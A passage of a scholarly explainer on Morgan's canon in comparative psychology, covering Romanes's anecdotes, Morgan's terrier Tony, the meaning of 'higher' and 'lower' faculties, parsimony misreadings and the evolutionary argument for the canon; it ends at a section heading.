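# What "higher" and "lower" mean in Morgan's canon, and whether the ranking applies to artificial systems

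## What is Morgan's canon, and why do "higher" and "lower" need interpreting?

Morgan's canon is a rule for explaining animal behaviour. Its author, Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), taught geology and zoology at Bristol and helped to found comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ between species. Most writers quote the wording from his 1894 book, *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*: "In no case may we interpret an action as ..." if we can interpret it as the outcome of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale".

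A faculty is a mental capacity or process, such as memory. The psychological scale orders faculties from lower to higher. Applying the canon requires that ordering, but its famous sentence does not provide it. Readers have supplied it in different ways. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, repeats another psychologist's remark that the canon is perhaps the most quoted statement in the history of the field, and adds that it is perhaps also the most misrepresented. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, complains that critics have not all attacked the same version of it. Scientists who appeal to the canon also have different principles in mind.

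### Romanes and the stories of clever animals

Darwin's theory of evolution led naturalists to expect continuity between human and animal minds, and Darwin's protégé George John Romanes set out to document it. He gathered reports of intelligent behaviour in organisms from amoebae to apes. Most were anecdotes of chance observations that he had made himself, found in print, or received from correspondents.

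In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), Romanes cited about six reports of cats that opened a door by its thumb-latch, and he had often watched his coachman's cat do the same. She sprang at the handle, held on with one forepaw, pressed the thumb-piece with the other and pushed against the doorpost with her hind legs. Romanes concluded that such cats have "a very definite idea as to the mechanical properties of a door". In his reconstruction of their reasoning, the cat sees a person's hand work the latch and wonders why a paw should not do as well. He admitted, though, that nobody had observed the steps between a cat's first attempt and its mastery of the latch.

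Morgan had been objecting to this way of reporting since 1886. *Building a science of animal minds* (Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, 2017) describes his main complaint as being that witnesses mixed facts with inferences. One witness had seen an orangutan untie three knots that made a rope too short to reach a key, and wrote that the animal recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". The witness saw the untying but inferred the recognition, and someone else watching the same scene might not have drawn that inference.

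The two men also disagreed about what counts as reason. Romanes tended to treat any learning from individual experience as reason. Morgan put a third category, intelligence, between instinct and reason. It covered most of what psychologists now call associative learning, which links events, or actions and outcomes, through repeated pairing. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich illustrate the disagreement with a dog that learns to enter a river further upstream, which compensates for the current. Romanes would say the dog understands what the current does to a swimmer, while Morgan would say it may only have linked one starting point with mud and another with an easy landing.

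Thomas rejects the view, often found in textbooks, that the canon was a revolt against Romanes. He argues that Romanes had laid down conservative principles for using anecdotes, and that Morgan mourned him as a friend to whom he owed a great deal. Thomas does grant that Romanes may have gone too far in the case of the cats and the latches.

### Tony and the garden gate

Morgan had his own latch story, about a fox terrier called Tony. The iron gate had vertical bars five or six inches apart and stood between two stretches of low wall topped with similar rails. The latch was about a foot above the top of the wall, and lifting it let the gate swing open under its own weight. Once Tony had learned the trick, he put his head under the latch, raised it and waited for the gate to open.

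A passer-by who saw only this might well credit the dog with understanding. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reprints a version of the passage that includes the thoughts this observer might suppose Tony has, in rough form: "The latch holds it. I'll lift the latch." The higher explanation is that Tony understands how the latch keeps the gate shut and lifts it as a means to an end.

Morgan, however, had watched the habit form, and he describes it in the chapter of the *Introduction* on whether animals reason. When let out of the front door, Tony ran up and down the wall for three or four minutes, poking his head between the bars to look at the road. He had been through the gate many times and had had every chance to see his master lift the latch, yet he paid the gate no special attention. Then he happened to put his head out beneath the latch and lifted it. He drew back and began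 to look out somewhere else, then noticed the gate swinging open and ran out. From then on, Morgan left the gate for Tony to open. Tony put his head in the wrong places less and less often, but he needed nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right gap and lift the latch without fumbling.

According to the lower explanation, Tony happened to make a movement that worked, and repetition turned it into a habit. Morgan used the phrase "trial and error" for another of Tony's lessons, in which the dog needed an afternoon to find that a stick with a heavy knob is easiest to carry near the knob.

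Tony's slow progress counts against the higher explanation, since a dog that had seen what the latch does should not have needed a dozen outings. It does not fully settle what he knew by the end of them, because an animal could hit on a trick by luck and come to understand it later. Morgan reports in a later book, *The Animal Mind*, that Tony kept to the same trick for the remaining five or six years of his life, and that no amount of biscuits would get him to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head. A dog that knew the latch had to go up would presumably have cared less about which part of his head he used, though Tony might have understood this and kept to his old method out of habit.

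Here Morgan relied mainly on observation. He brings in the canon only to answer someone who objects that we can never find out what passed through the dog's mind. In another case he had to rely on the canon alone, because nobody had recorded how the dog learned. This dog, a terrier, used to chase a rabbit nearly every morning along a curved shrubbery, and every time the rabbit escaped into a drain at the far end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain, waited and caught the rabbit. Andrew Wilson, who published the story, credited the dog with concluding that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan replied that the sight of the rabbit could have come to suggest the drain, and that anyone who adopts the canon must therefore accept the simpler account.

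The psychologist L. T. Hobhouse did not believe in the geometry either, but he thought a link between rabbit and drain could not explain the run. The dog wants to catch the rabbit, so he argued that it needs the idea of the rabbit *at* the drain, as something about to happen. He called that idea a judgment. Morgan answered that this kind of expectation was just what he had meant by intelligence. The two men therefore disagreed about how to describe even the simpler explanation.

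### How the wording changed

In *Animal Life and Intelligence* (1890–91), Morgan advised readers to assume that an animal's inferences stay at the level of perception unless reason is needed to explain well-observed facts. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich treat this advice as a possible precursor to the canon. Morgan stated the canon itself in August 1892, in a paper for the International Congress of Experimental Psychology in London. Radick (2000) gives the text in *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason*. The 1892 version has "an animal activity" where the commonly quoted 1894 sentence has "an action", and it requires that the lower faculty can "fairly" explain the activity. Without "fairly", the 1894 rule looks harsher, because read literally it accepts any lower explanation that someone can construct. In the second edition of the 1894 book, published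 in 1903, Morgan includes the word when he restates the rule at the end of the chapter.

In the 1903 text, Morgan also offered an alternative wording for readers who dislike the word "faculty", which he worried might suggest a mind made up of separate and independent departments. It refers to "higher psychological processes" and processes lower in "the scale of psychological evolution and development". This gives a hint of what the scale measures, which the earlier wordings called only "the psychological scale".

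Morgan adds that the canon "by no means excludes" a higher interpretation of a particular activity if we already have independent evidence that the higher process occurs in that animal. If separate experiments had established that Tony understood simple mechanisms, Morgan would not have objected to crediting him with understanding this one. Morgan had already made this point in 1894, when he answered the complaint that the canon is ungenerous to animals. He replied that we know a human neighbour can have both higher and lower motives, and which of them lay behind a given deed is of little general interest, whereas with an animal we have yet to find out whether the higher faculty exists at all. Steward infers that the canon applies to types of behaviour, such as web-spinning in spiders, and was not meant for deciding what lay behind a single act.

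### Three questions about one rule

Later debate tends to conflate three questions: what determines the order of the scale, how an observer should use that order, and what justifies using it that way. Tony's case helps to separate them.

Trial and error could be ranked below an understanding of latches by phylogeny, the branching history of descent that connects species, if learning by association appeared earlier in that history. Mental states could also be ranked by their order of intentionality, which depends on what they are about. A child who thinks there are biscuits in the tin has a first-order state, about the world. If her brother thinks that she thinks so, he has a second-order state, about a state of mind. This ranking would not separate the two explanations of Tony's trick, because neither involves a thought about anyone's thoughts. The choice of ranking also affects where the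 canon applies, since a ranking by descent cannot cover a computer program, which has no ancestors.

Even if everyone agreed on the order, an observer might either conclude that Tony did not understand the latch or merely decline to say that he did. Morgan can be quoted in support of either response. In the chapter that introduces the canon, he says we are bound "not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" without good reason, which is compatible with having no opinion. In the case of the rabbit, he goes further and requires us to accept the lower account. Critics have mostly objected to this stronger demand. Steward, for example, agrees with the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick that we should be agnostic when the evidence favours neither explanation, and she would also call for more experiments.

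Morgan changed his justification for the canon while leaving the rule almost untouched. On Radick's account, Morgan justified it in 1892 by the doctrine that animals lack language and therefore probably lack reason. By 1894 he had replaced the argument from language with one from evolution, but he still ranked reason above intelligence. This shows that one can keep a ranking and replace the grounds for using it. Radick's explanation for the change, that Morgan feared someone was about to prove that apes can speak, is more speculative than the claim that the change occurred.

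Many readers justify the canon in a way that Morgan rejected. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dominant interpretation today treats the canon as a principle of parsimony, a preference for the simplest explanation. Morgan thought that crediting an animal with reason was often the simpler explanation of its behavior, and that this simplicity was no argument for accepting it. He pointed out that a sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado's canyon than ages of wear by a stream. Someone who takes "lower" to mean "simpler", and then defends the canon because simpler explanations are more likely to be true, is using simplicity both to define the ranking and to justify preferring lower explanations. An objection to the justification can then look like an objection to the ranking.

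There are four main readings of the ranking. On the evolutionary reading, lower faculties evolved earlier or are more widespread among species, as associative learning is among vertebrates, honeybees and cuttlefish. On the sophistication reading, lower faculties are less cognitively sophisticated, so Tony's habit ranks below a grasp of mechanism regardless of the history of either. On the dependence reading, one faculty is higher than another if having it requires having the other, as understanding latches might require an ability to link events. On the default reading, "lower" only marks the hypothesis to keep until evidence displaces it, which in Tony's case would be trial and error, and doesn't describe the faculties themselves.

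## What did Morgan himself mean by a psychological scale?

Morgan introduces the canon at the end of a chapter called "Other Minds than Ours", but he does not define the scale it depends on. Most of the chapter is about how anyone can know what happens in another mind. His answer limits what can be placed on the scale, but the order emerges only in the last few pages of the chapter and in the rest of the book.

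### Double induction

Morgan uses induction to mean observing facts, framing hypotheses to explain them, and checking those hypotheses against the facts. Chemists and astronomers do this with outward facts only. Morgan argues that studying other minds is doubly inductive, because the student has to do this for both behaviour, which anyone can observe, and their own consciousness, which only they can observe. The student then uses what they have learned from introspection to interpret the behaviour.

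Morgan learned the outward facts by watching Tony at the gate for three weeks. But to say whether the dog understood the latch, he also needed to know how grasping what a latch does differs from merely getting into the habit of pushing it, and he could learn this only from his own experience.

Morgan expected people who worked with animals to find this over-subtle and to say that it is enough to observe carefully and explain what one sees in the most natural way. He replied that the "natural" way is how we explain a neighbour's actions, by assuming motives like our own. These observers therefore rely on introspection too, but without training in it. He granted that a farmer or a gamekeeper needs nothing better, since a rough interpretation can serve every practical purpose even if it is wrong.

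In 1886 Morgan thought that no science could come of interpreting animals by analogy with himself. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, he held that we can check our guesses about other people by talking to them but have no such check with animals. He compared the project to doing astronomy with mirrors of varying and unknown curvature. He was still using the method in 1894, but on Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's account he now expected long and careful study of how a behaviour develops to separate one psychological explanation from another.

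### The chronometer and the kitchen clock

Morgan illustrates the limits of the method with a chronometer, a precision timepiece driven by a mainspring. Suppose it could reason and wanted to understand other timepieces that it could not open. It could watch their hands and listen to their ticking, but it would have to explain both in terms of its own mechanism. This would sometimes help. If it knew that it had a device to compensate for changes in temperature, and saw another clock's rate vary with temperature, it could infer that the other clock had no such device. But it would also assume that every clock had a mainspring and some sort of balance wheel, because introspection would never have shown it falling weights or a pendulum.

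He then changes the story to allow for anatomy. The chronometer can now take other timepieces apart, though not itself. Some have practically identical works, which it believes are just like its own, so it infers that they have a similar psychology. Others have simpler, less finished works built on the same principles, so it infers that their psychology is less developed but has probably evolved along similar lines. It then opens a kitchen clock, finds familiar cog-wheels and chains but also unfamiliar weights and a pendulum, and declines to give a definite opinion on the clock's psychology.

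The matching chronometers stand for other people and the simpler timepieces for other vertebrates. The kitchen clock stands for insects, crustaceans, molluscs and all other animals whose nervous systems have a different plan from ours. Morgan was sure that ants and bees profit by experience, but he thought their mental states might be quite unlike human ones. He argued that living in the same world as us has not given ants bodies like ours, so there is no reason to expect its demands to have given them minds like ours. He confined the book to mental states that accompany activity in the cerebral hemispheres of the higher vertebrates.

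Morgan's scale can therefore include only processes that humans can find by introspection, and in this book he meant to use it only on animals with brains of the same general type as ours. If some animal's mind worked on the equivalent of weights and a pendulum, its faculties would have no place on the scale, so they could not be ranked as higher or lower than ours.

The philosopher George Herbert Mead objected to Morgan's clock analogy in his *Review of "An Introduction to Comparative Psychology" by C. Lloyd Morgan* (1895). He argued that such an analogy does little harm among people, because it only reminds us how to tell the mental from the physical in others, which we learn as social beings while learning to do the same in ourselves. Beyond human minds, he thought, nothing corrects the analogy where it goes wrong. He wanted comparative psychologists to replace their illustrations with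 definitions. His complaint is fair to the extent that Morgan does infer similar minds from similar brains among vertebrates, and the analogy makes that inference look safer than it is. But Morgan used it mainly to warn readers about the animals least like us, which also worried Mead.

### Three ways to measure a dog

Morgan raises the objection that if we can read an animal's mind only with the human mind as a key, we should be able to use that key freely. He says this might be valid if we ignored evolution. He assumes that organisms have diverged as they became more complex, that their minds have become more complex along with their bodies, and that humans have gone furthest so far. The task is then to find out what mental level a given animal has reached. He describes three methods of doing so, with a diagram in which the human mind has three faculties in ascending order.

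Morgan gives no numbers, but invented ones make the differences easier to see. A human might have, for example, 10 units of the lowest faculty, 8 of the middle one and 6 of the highest.

| | Lowest faculty | Middle faculty | Highest faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Dog, by the method of levels | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog, by the method of uniform reduction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Dog, by the method of variation | 12 | 5 | 1 |

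The method of levels treats each faculty as a storey of fixed height. The whole human building is 24 units high and the dog reaches 16, so it has all of the lowest storey, most of the middle one and none of the top. In Morgan's words, such a dog is "just like me, without my higher faculties". Under uniform reduction the dog has everything a human has, in the same proportions but in smaller amounts, here exactly half. Under variation each faculty can be larger or smaller than the human one independently of the others. This dog surpasses its owner in the lowest faculty, has about two thirds of the middle one and very little of the highest. (Anyone who checks the passage in the common online transcription will find the two animals in the diagram labelled "1" and "a" at one point. Morgan has just defined *a* as the human, so the labels should be *b* and *c*.)

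Morgan thought variation the most probable of the three. He reasoned that if natural selection shaped minds, the faculties that gave a decisive advantage should have developed to suit each animal's conditions of life, which differ. He added that observation seemed to support this and that few people who knew animals would hesitate to accept it. He also called variation the most difficult method, because it is the least anthropomorphic. An observer who assumes levels or uniform reduction can work out all of a dog's faculties from the human pattern with one figure, either the height the dog reaches or the fraction by which it falls short. Under variation, the observer needs a separate figure for every faculty and can get any of them wrong.

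The same difference determines whether species form a ladder. If each animal has a single figure, we can rank any two. But suppose a monkey scores 9, 6 and 2, against the dog's 12, 5 and 1. The dog is ahead in the lowest faculty and the monkey in the other two. Calling either animal higher overall would require a rule for weighting the faculties, and Morgan offers none. He still puts humans at the maximum of mental complexity, but below them the method of variation gives no general ranking of dogs, monkeys and parrots.

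Morgan's canon ranks mental faculties and doesn't need a ranking of species. To interpret the behavior of his terrier Tony, Morgan had to know that habit ranks below an understanding of means and ends, but not whether terriers rank below monkeys. Critics who read "psychological scale" as a ranking of species with humans at the top are therefore attacking something that Morgan's preferred method does not provide.

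Still, the diagram does not show why one faculty counts as lower than another, because Morgan assumes the order in drawing it. He says that the three faculties only illustrate the methods. The method of variation alone would even allow an animal with scores of 0, 0 and 6, which would have reason but no habit. Morgan would have ruled this animal out, because he believed that higher faculties evolve from lower precursors. He also rests his argument for the canon on this belief, and it allowed him to include an animal with a zero for the highest faculty. He expected the objection that an evolutionist must find at least the germ of every human faculty in lower animals, and answered that this follows only if higher faculties cannot evolve from lower ones. Anyone who thinks they cannot must either credit the amoeba with all the human faculties in miniature or suppose that something other than natural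 evolution introduced the higher ones.

Variation is also limited, because it changes only the amounts of the faculties, which remain the human ones. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich credit Morgan with a broader idea, that the same faculty may take different forms in species with different senses and needs. That idea fits his caution about the kitchen clock, though his diagram cannot show a faculty taking different forms.

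### What stood on the scale

Thomas points out that the chapters after the canon cover the faculties in roughly ascending order. Morgan starts with the laws of association, then turns to memory, sensation and movement. Ten chapters later he asks whether animals perceive relations, and then whether they have conceptual thought and reason. Reflex and instinct rank below these faculties, though Morgan regarded some instincts as partly the product of learning.

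Morgan's main dividing line is between sense-experience and the perception of relations, such as "heavier than" or "because of". An animal with sense-experience has sensations, feelings of pleasure and discomfort, and memories, and it can link them by association. When it uses those links to adjust what it does, Morgan calls this intelligence. Borrowing from the American psychologist William James, he pictured consciousness as a wave, with a crest at the focus of attention and a dim margin around it. A creature may feel a relation in the margin, as part of handling a thing skilfully, without attending to the relation itself. In Morgan's terms, it perceives the relation only when it brings it into focus.

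Morgan uses this distinction to explain the pup that learned to carry a stick with a heavy knob at one end. The dog had to cope with the difference in weight between the ends, so in some sense it took account of that difference. But Morgan held that the relations might be "implicit in practical performance", which was enough to explain everything he had seen. Reason ranks higher because it works with general ideas, which a mind forms from relations it has already perceived. So once Morgan had concluded that animals do not perceive relations, he could directly conclude that they do not reason.

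Morgan changed how he used the word "perception", which can mislead anyone who reads his books in order. In *Animal Life and Intelligence* he used "perceptual" for the lower sort of inference, which does not require reason, but in the *Introduction* he placed the perception of relations on the higher side of the line. The boundary between lower and higher changed much less than his use of the word. He warned readers about the new usage in his preface, and in 1903 he added that he would now like to bring it back into line with that of other psychologists.

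Each stage takes its material from the one below. We sense the transition from one thing to another before we can attend to it, and we must attend to particular relations before we can generalise about them. Humans keep the lower stages when they gain the higher ones. Morgan writes in the last chapter that man "is not rational in place of being intelligent; he is both". The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson sees passages like this as containing an early idea of supervenience, a form of dependence between levels. Morgan himself does not say that "higher" means dependent in this way.

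Radick finds three stages of communication in the *Introduction* that match the stages of mind. Animals that merely sense relations can indicate, for example with a cry of alarm. Beings that perceive relations can describe, and beings that form general conceptions of them can explain. Morgan put animals at the bottom stage, human ancestors who no longer exist at the middle stage, and modern humans at the top.

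Morgan extended the same line to feelings, taste and conscience. He thought that a bower-bird enjoys the bright things it decorates its bower with, much as a person enjoys a colour. But the geometrical tracery in the chapter-house windows at Wells gives full pleasure only to someone who perceives how its parts are related, and he supposed that a Somerset rustic would be unmoved by it. A judgment of beauty requires more, because it compares a thing with a standard, and that comparison is itself a perceived relation. He therefore refused to infer such a judgment from mate choice. Even if a hen-bird chooses the brighter of two males, he may simply attract her more strongly, and she need not compare him with his rival, let alone with an ideal.

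The story of a Maltese terrier is a harder test of the line. The dog's owners had taught it to earn dessert by walking round a long dining table on its hind legs. It began dropping on all fours once it was out of sight, running round the far end and standing up again before it came back into view. The witness, Arthur Stradling, added that it looked back now and then to make sure nobody could see it. To be lying, the dog would need a thought like "I am on all fours, but they suppose I am on my hind legs". That is a second-order state, because it concerns what the diners believe, so a ranking by orders of intentionality would separate the two explanations here, unlike in Tony's case.

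Morgan imagined a history that involved no such thought. Whenever the dog dropped to the floor in view of its mistress, or arrived on all fours, it got no dessert. One day it ran most of the way round on four legs, and as it came near her, the link between "all fours" and "no dessert" made it jump up. It got its dessert, and after that it kept to the easiest routine that worked. Morgan does not discuss the backward glances. An association between being in view and losing dessert might explain them, and "to make sure" is the witness's inference rather than something he saw. Unlike in Tony's case, Morgan had no record of how the trick developed, and he said he regretted this. His history shows that learning could have produced the trick, but he needs the canon to conclude that it did.

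Morgan treated conscience the same way. One terrier stole a piece of cold tongue, laid it uneaten at its mistress's feet and crawled off in apparent misery. Morgan accepted that the dog had felt a painful conflict between hunger and obedience. He did not accept that it knew it had done wrong, since that would mean comparing the act with a standard. When his friend T. Mann Jones reported that a dog called Punch had growled at him and then recognised its own violation of an "ought", Morgan answered that the ought was in Mann Jones's mind, not Punch's.

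At the end of the book, Morgan considered an objection to his own argument. He had begun by comparing himself to a chronometer that could learn nothing distinct about the works of the animal clock, yet he was now saying what the clock lacked. He admitted that a few stories did seem to call for reason, but he expected that they would no longer do so if all the circumstances were known, and said he would change his mind if experiments went the other way. He also conceded that his whole argument rested on the canon and would fall with it. Because Morgan used the canon to conclude that animals, so far as we can tell, stay below the line, that conclusion can't be used as independent support for the canon.

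### Simple explanations and simple minds

The Maltese terrier also shows why some of Morgan's readers thought he was making things complicated. "The dog is cheating" is short and covers everything, whereas Morgan's own account needs a series of lucky trials. Crediting the animal with reason can therefore seem simpler.

Morgan answered this objection by citing the canyon of the Colorado and two other cases in which science rejects the simplest explanation. Direct creation explains the living world far more simply than evolution does. The theory that instincts are habits acquired by earlier generations and passed on was simpler than that of the biologist August Weismann, who denied that habits can be inherited.

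Geologists had evidence about rivers, and biologists had evidence about descent, that counted against the simpler explanations. The examples therefore do not cover cases where the evidence is equal, and someone who uses simplicity only to break ties could accept all three. Morgan's wording allows for this, since he says only that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of an explanation's truth.

Morgan also replies that the explanation by reason is short only because it assumes a complicated animal. "The dog is cheating" is only four words long, but for it to be true, the dog must be able to represent what the diners believe. Morgan objects to assuming so complex a mind without good inductive grounds, merely because doing so shortens the explanation.

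Thomas uses this passage to show that generations of psychologists have misrepresented the canon as a rule of parsimony. He finds the misreading in Margaret Washburn's 1908 textbook and thinks that Edwin Boring's history of experimental psychology, first published in 1929, did much to spread it. By then writers were treating the canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the explanation with the fewest assumptions. Thomas is right that Morgan rejected simplicity as a test of explanations. But he is wrong to add that Morgan regarded reasoning as a simpler *process* than intelligence. Morgan says that reasoning gives the simpler explanation but involves a more complex mind.

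The mistake matters because Morgan does use the word "simpler" in favour of lower explanations. He would accept that the Maltese terrier lied only if no "simpler hypothesis" could account for the behaviour, and he calls the rabbit-chasing dog's intelligence "the simpler exercise". These remarks are consistent with what he says about canyons if he means simpler minds and not shorter explanations. He also argues that a real lie by the terrier would need everything his own account needs, plus a thought about the diners. The parsimony reading therefore has some basis in Morgan's text, which gives some support to the idea that lower faculties are less complex, but none to the idea that we should prefer lower explanations because they are short.

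Thomas also attacks the still common misreading of the canon as a ban on anthropomorphism, the practice of interpreting animals in human terms. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* (2018) presents the canon as the sharpest verdict against anthropomorphism in comparative psychology, though it acknowledges that Morgan seldom criticised Darwin or Romanes directly. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* (2023) quotes the fuller 1903 wording and takes it as a warning against applying human explanations to other animals. Double induction makes a complete ban impossible, because on Morgan's view we can describe an animal's mind only in terms taken from our own. Thomas concludes that Morgan's position would please the most liberal-minded researcher in animal cognition today. That is probably too generous. Such a researcher might like double induction, but Morgan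 used it to deny animals reason, conscience and a sense of truth, and he thought the method of variation had the advantage of being the least anthropomorphic way to measure them.

### Whose scale was it?

Historians have traced the scale to several people, and they disagree about what Morgan wanted it for. Evan Arnet argues that the canon works as Morgan intended only if one also assumes that mental evolution forms a linear sequence, an idea that owes much to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution. This assumption is compatible with the method of variation if the sequence consists of faculties, because minds could then develop through the same stages in the same order while different species strengthened different stages. Morgan's references to ascending "stadia" in mental development fit Arnet's view well.

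In his preface, Morgan acknowledges a more specific debt to Spencer, whose description of relations as "the momentary feelings accompanying transitions" in consciousness was the starting point for Morgan's own account of perceiving relations. Spencer therefore helped to define the most important boundary on the scale. His idea may have reached Morgan partly through James. Radick notes that James quotes the same passage in his *Principles of Psychology*, and thinks that reading James around 1891 led Morgan to put the theme at the centre of his work.

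Radick's main candidate is Friedrich Max Müller, an Oxford scholar of Sanskrit who taught that there is no thought without words and that only humans have either. Morgan had agreed with much of this since 1882. He accepted that a dog that sees a biscuit expects a certain smell and taste, so it perceives the biscuit mainly as something good to eat. But he denied that the dog could think about eatability apart from any biscuit, because that requires a word. On this account, the distinction between intelligence and reason began as a distinction between creatures without language and creatures with it. The evidence is strong, since Morgan cited Müller repeatedly and Müller wrote to him in 1887 as a "countryman in philosophy".

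Morgan may have feared that Richard Lynch Garner, an American naturalist, would prove that apes could speak. Garner had been recording monkeys with Edison's phonograph and claimed to have translated some of their words. In 1892 he left for the Congo to record wild apes, though he failed to get a phonograph for the journey. Morgan knew of Garner's plan and reviewed his book that September. In August 1893 Morgan wrote that he would not be at all ashamed to change his mind about animal reason before the end of the year. Radick connects this remark with Garner's expected return. The timing fits, but Morgan had recently begun his own experiments, and he might well have made the remark because he wanted experiments to decide the question, without thinking of Garner. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich leave the matter open.

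After Morgan repeated, in *Animal Life and Intelligence*, the claim that young birds are born with detailed knowledge of their world, Mann Jones wrote to tell him that his own observations disagreed. Morgan then raised chicks in an incubator in his study. They pecked at things soon after hatching but had to practise seizing food, and they learned to avoid nasty caterpillars only by tasting them. Arnet gives a different reason for Morgan's interest in how behaviour develops. As biologists lost confidence that animals inherit their parents' habits, they could no longer easily explain how complex behaviour was acquired, which gave Morgan a motive for studying how each individual acquires it. Both accounts could be true, since Mann Jones's letter could have prompted work for which Morgan already had a theoretical reason.

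From this background Fitzpatrick and Goodrich conclude that we should see the canon primarily as a call for experiments, and only secondarily as a preference for lower explanations. Their view explains the preface well. There Morgan urges anyone who sees an animal do something clever to investigate it, and he gives more weight to his own sustained observations of dogs getting sticks through railings than to two correspondents' reports of dogs that managed it without bungling. But their view gives the scale very little role, because a researcher can test rival explanations without ranking them. Morgan did use the ranking when he judged the cases of the hen-bird and the Maltese terrier. He chose the lower explanation in both, without an experiment on either animal.

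Morgan thought that the lower faculties evolved earlier, belonged to less complex minds and supplied the material for the higher ones. Because he expected these orders to agree, he never had to say which one ultimately made a faculty lower. He came closest to choosing in his 1903 rewording, which mentions evolution and development and so favours the historical order.

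## Does "lower" mean evolved earlier?

Morgan's 1903 wording ranks processes on a scale of "evolution and development", which can be read to mean that lower faculties evolved earlier. Thomas reads Morgan this way and describes the canon as a rule for a hierarchy of processes that had evolved by natural selection. This reading also fits Morgan's defence of the canon, which is an argument from evolution. If that argument works, the order in which faculties evolved could both define the scale and give observers a reason to start with the lowest faculties.

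### Morgan's argument, step by step

Morgan sets out the argument in a few sentences at the end of the chapter that introduces the canon. It has four steps:

1. Higher faculties evolve from lower precursors.
2. Any given animal may therefore be at a stage where it has a lower faculty but not yet a higher one.
3. Nobody should therefore assume that the animal has the higher faculty until there are good reasons to think so.
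4. Nobody should therefore explain its behaviour by the higher faculty if the lower one can fairly explain it.

The first step matters less than it seems to. The second step requires only that an animal can have the lower faculty without the higher one, which a believer in special creation could accept. Morgan needed the first step only to answer the evolutionists who expected to find the beginnings of every human faculty in the amoeba.

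The third step is reasonable, but the same caution applies in the other direction. If we don't know whether a dog has reached the stage of reasoning, we shouldn't assume either that it has or that it hasn't.

Morgan moves from the third step to the fourth with the phrase "In other words", as if the two were equivalent, but they are not. Romanes inferred that cats understand latches from watching what his coachman's cat did. The third step permits such an inference if there are good reasons for it, but the fourth forbids it whenever a lower faculty could have produced the same behaviour. That amounts to ruling that the behaviour is not a good reason when a lower explanation is available, and Morgan does not explain in this passage why that should be so.

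### Sober's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober rejected this argument in 1998, and Steward endorses his objection. Even if every higher faculty evolved from a lower one, the lower faculty is not necessarily more likely to explain a given piece of behaviour, because it may have atrophied as the higher one evolved.

Whales descend from land mammals that walked on four legs, so in their lineage legs are older than tail flukes. That does not make it likely that a whale moves about on legs. The order in which two traits evolved does not determine which one an animal uses now, or whether it still has both.

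Steward concludes that there is no prior probability that a lower capacity, rather than a higher one, explains a given pattern of activity. This is slightly too strong, because a biologist might know that one capacity is common and the other rare, which could make one explanation more probable before anyone has watched the animal. Still, the objection shows that the order in which the capacities evolved cannot establish such a probability by itself.

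Morgan had a partial answer, since he believed that humans keep their lower faculties when they gain higher ones. But this does not follow from the claim that higher faculties have lower precursors. A lineage could start with habit, acquire reason and then lose habit, and its reason would still have evolved from a lower precursor. Even if animals always keep the lower faculty, they may not use it for the behaviour in question. A person who can open a gate by habit can also open it by thinking about the latch.

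### The argument with two more assumptions

Philosophers have generally considered Morgan's argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, although one of them is among the argument's best-known critics. They ground the argument in two assumptions that they attribute to Morgan. The retention assumption is that an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one. The advantage assumption is that a new faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage. They mainly aim to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's larger framework, not to defend the argument or the canon, so calling the argument "good" does not commit them to thinking that both assumptions are true.

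The case of Tony, Morgan's terrier, shows how the two assumptions might close the gap between the third and fourth steps. Suppose habit is enough to explain how Tony lifts the latch. By the retention assumption, a dog that understood latches could also form habits. This rules out a dog with understanding but no habit, which would be the mental equivalent of the legless whale. Tony therefore has habit in either case, and the only question is whether to credit him with understanding as well.

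Under the advantage assumption, understanding would have evolved in dogs only if it had given their ancestors some benefit that habit did not. Lifting a latch doesn't count, because dogs can learn to do it by habit. Tony's trick is therefore no reason to think that understanding evolved in dogs. Under the canon, anyone who believes it did must find something else dogs do that habit cannot explain.

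Without the retention assumption, a lineage could have understanding but no habit. Understanding might then have evolved because it helped with tasks such as opening latches, and Tony's trick could be an example of its original use. Without the advantage assumption, understanding might be a by-product of something else, such as a larger brain. It would then need no use, and failing to find one would be little evidence that dogs lacked it.

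Even with both assumptions, the argument justifies only withholding the higher explanation. To conclude that Tony does *not* understand the latch, an observer would also have to show that if dogs had such understanding, its special benefit would have appeared in the behaviour people have studied, and three weeks of behaviour at a garden gate would hardly be enough to show that.

The assumption that only advantageous faculties evolve is also open to doubt. In the chapter on the canon, Morgan expects evolution to develop the faculties that give a "decisive advantage". He might have believed this without believing the stronger claim that *only* such faculties evolve, so support for that claim has to come from elsewhere in his work.

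Great apes make the assumption hard to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, captive apes develop abilities not found in their wild relatives, including sign language. Selection cannot have favoured signing in animals that never signed. The faculties behind it may be by-products, which would make the assumption false, or they may have evolved because they helped with something else, possibly something that looks nothing like signing. Researchers often don't know where to look for such advantages. One hypothesis is that life in complex social groups favoured complex cognition, but many cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, live short, solitary lives. If they turn out to reason about causes, some other pressure was probably responsible.

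A new faculty could also be useful without producing any new behaviour. Steward repeats an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about noughts and crosses. A player could memorise every possible game, but a set of rules works just as well and takes less computing power. Fodor was criticising the appeal to simplicity, but a higher faculty might likewise have evolved because it did an old job more efficiently. If so, habit might in principle explain everything the animal did, and an observer who followed the canon would have no reason to credit it with the higher faculty.

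The two assumptions imply an order of appearance, though they include no dates. If reason requires habit, then reason cannot have appeared before habit in any lineage. This order follows from the requirement, so knowing exactly when each faculty arose would not strengthen the argument. The argument therefore supports the dependence reading at least as well as the evolutionary one.

### Age, rank and spread

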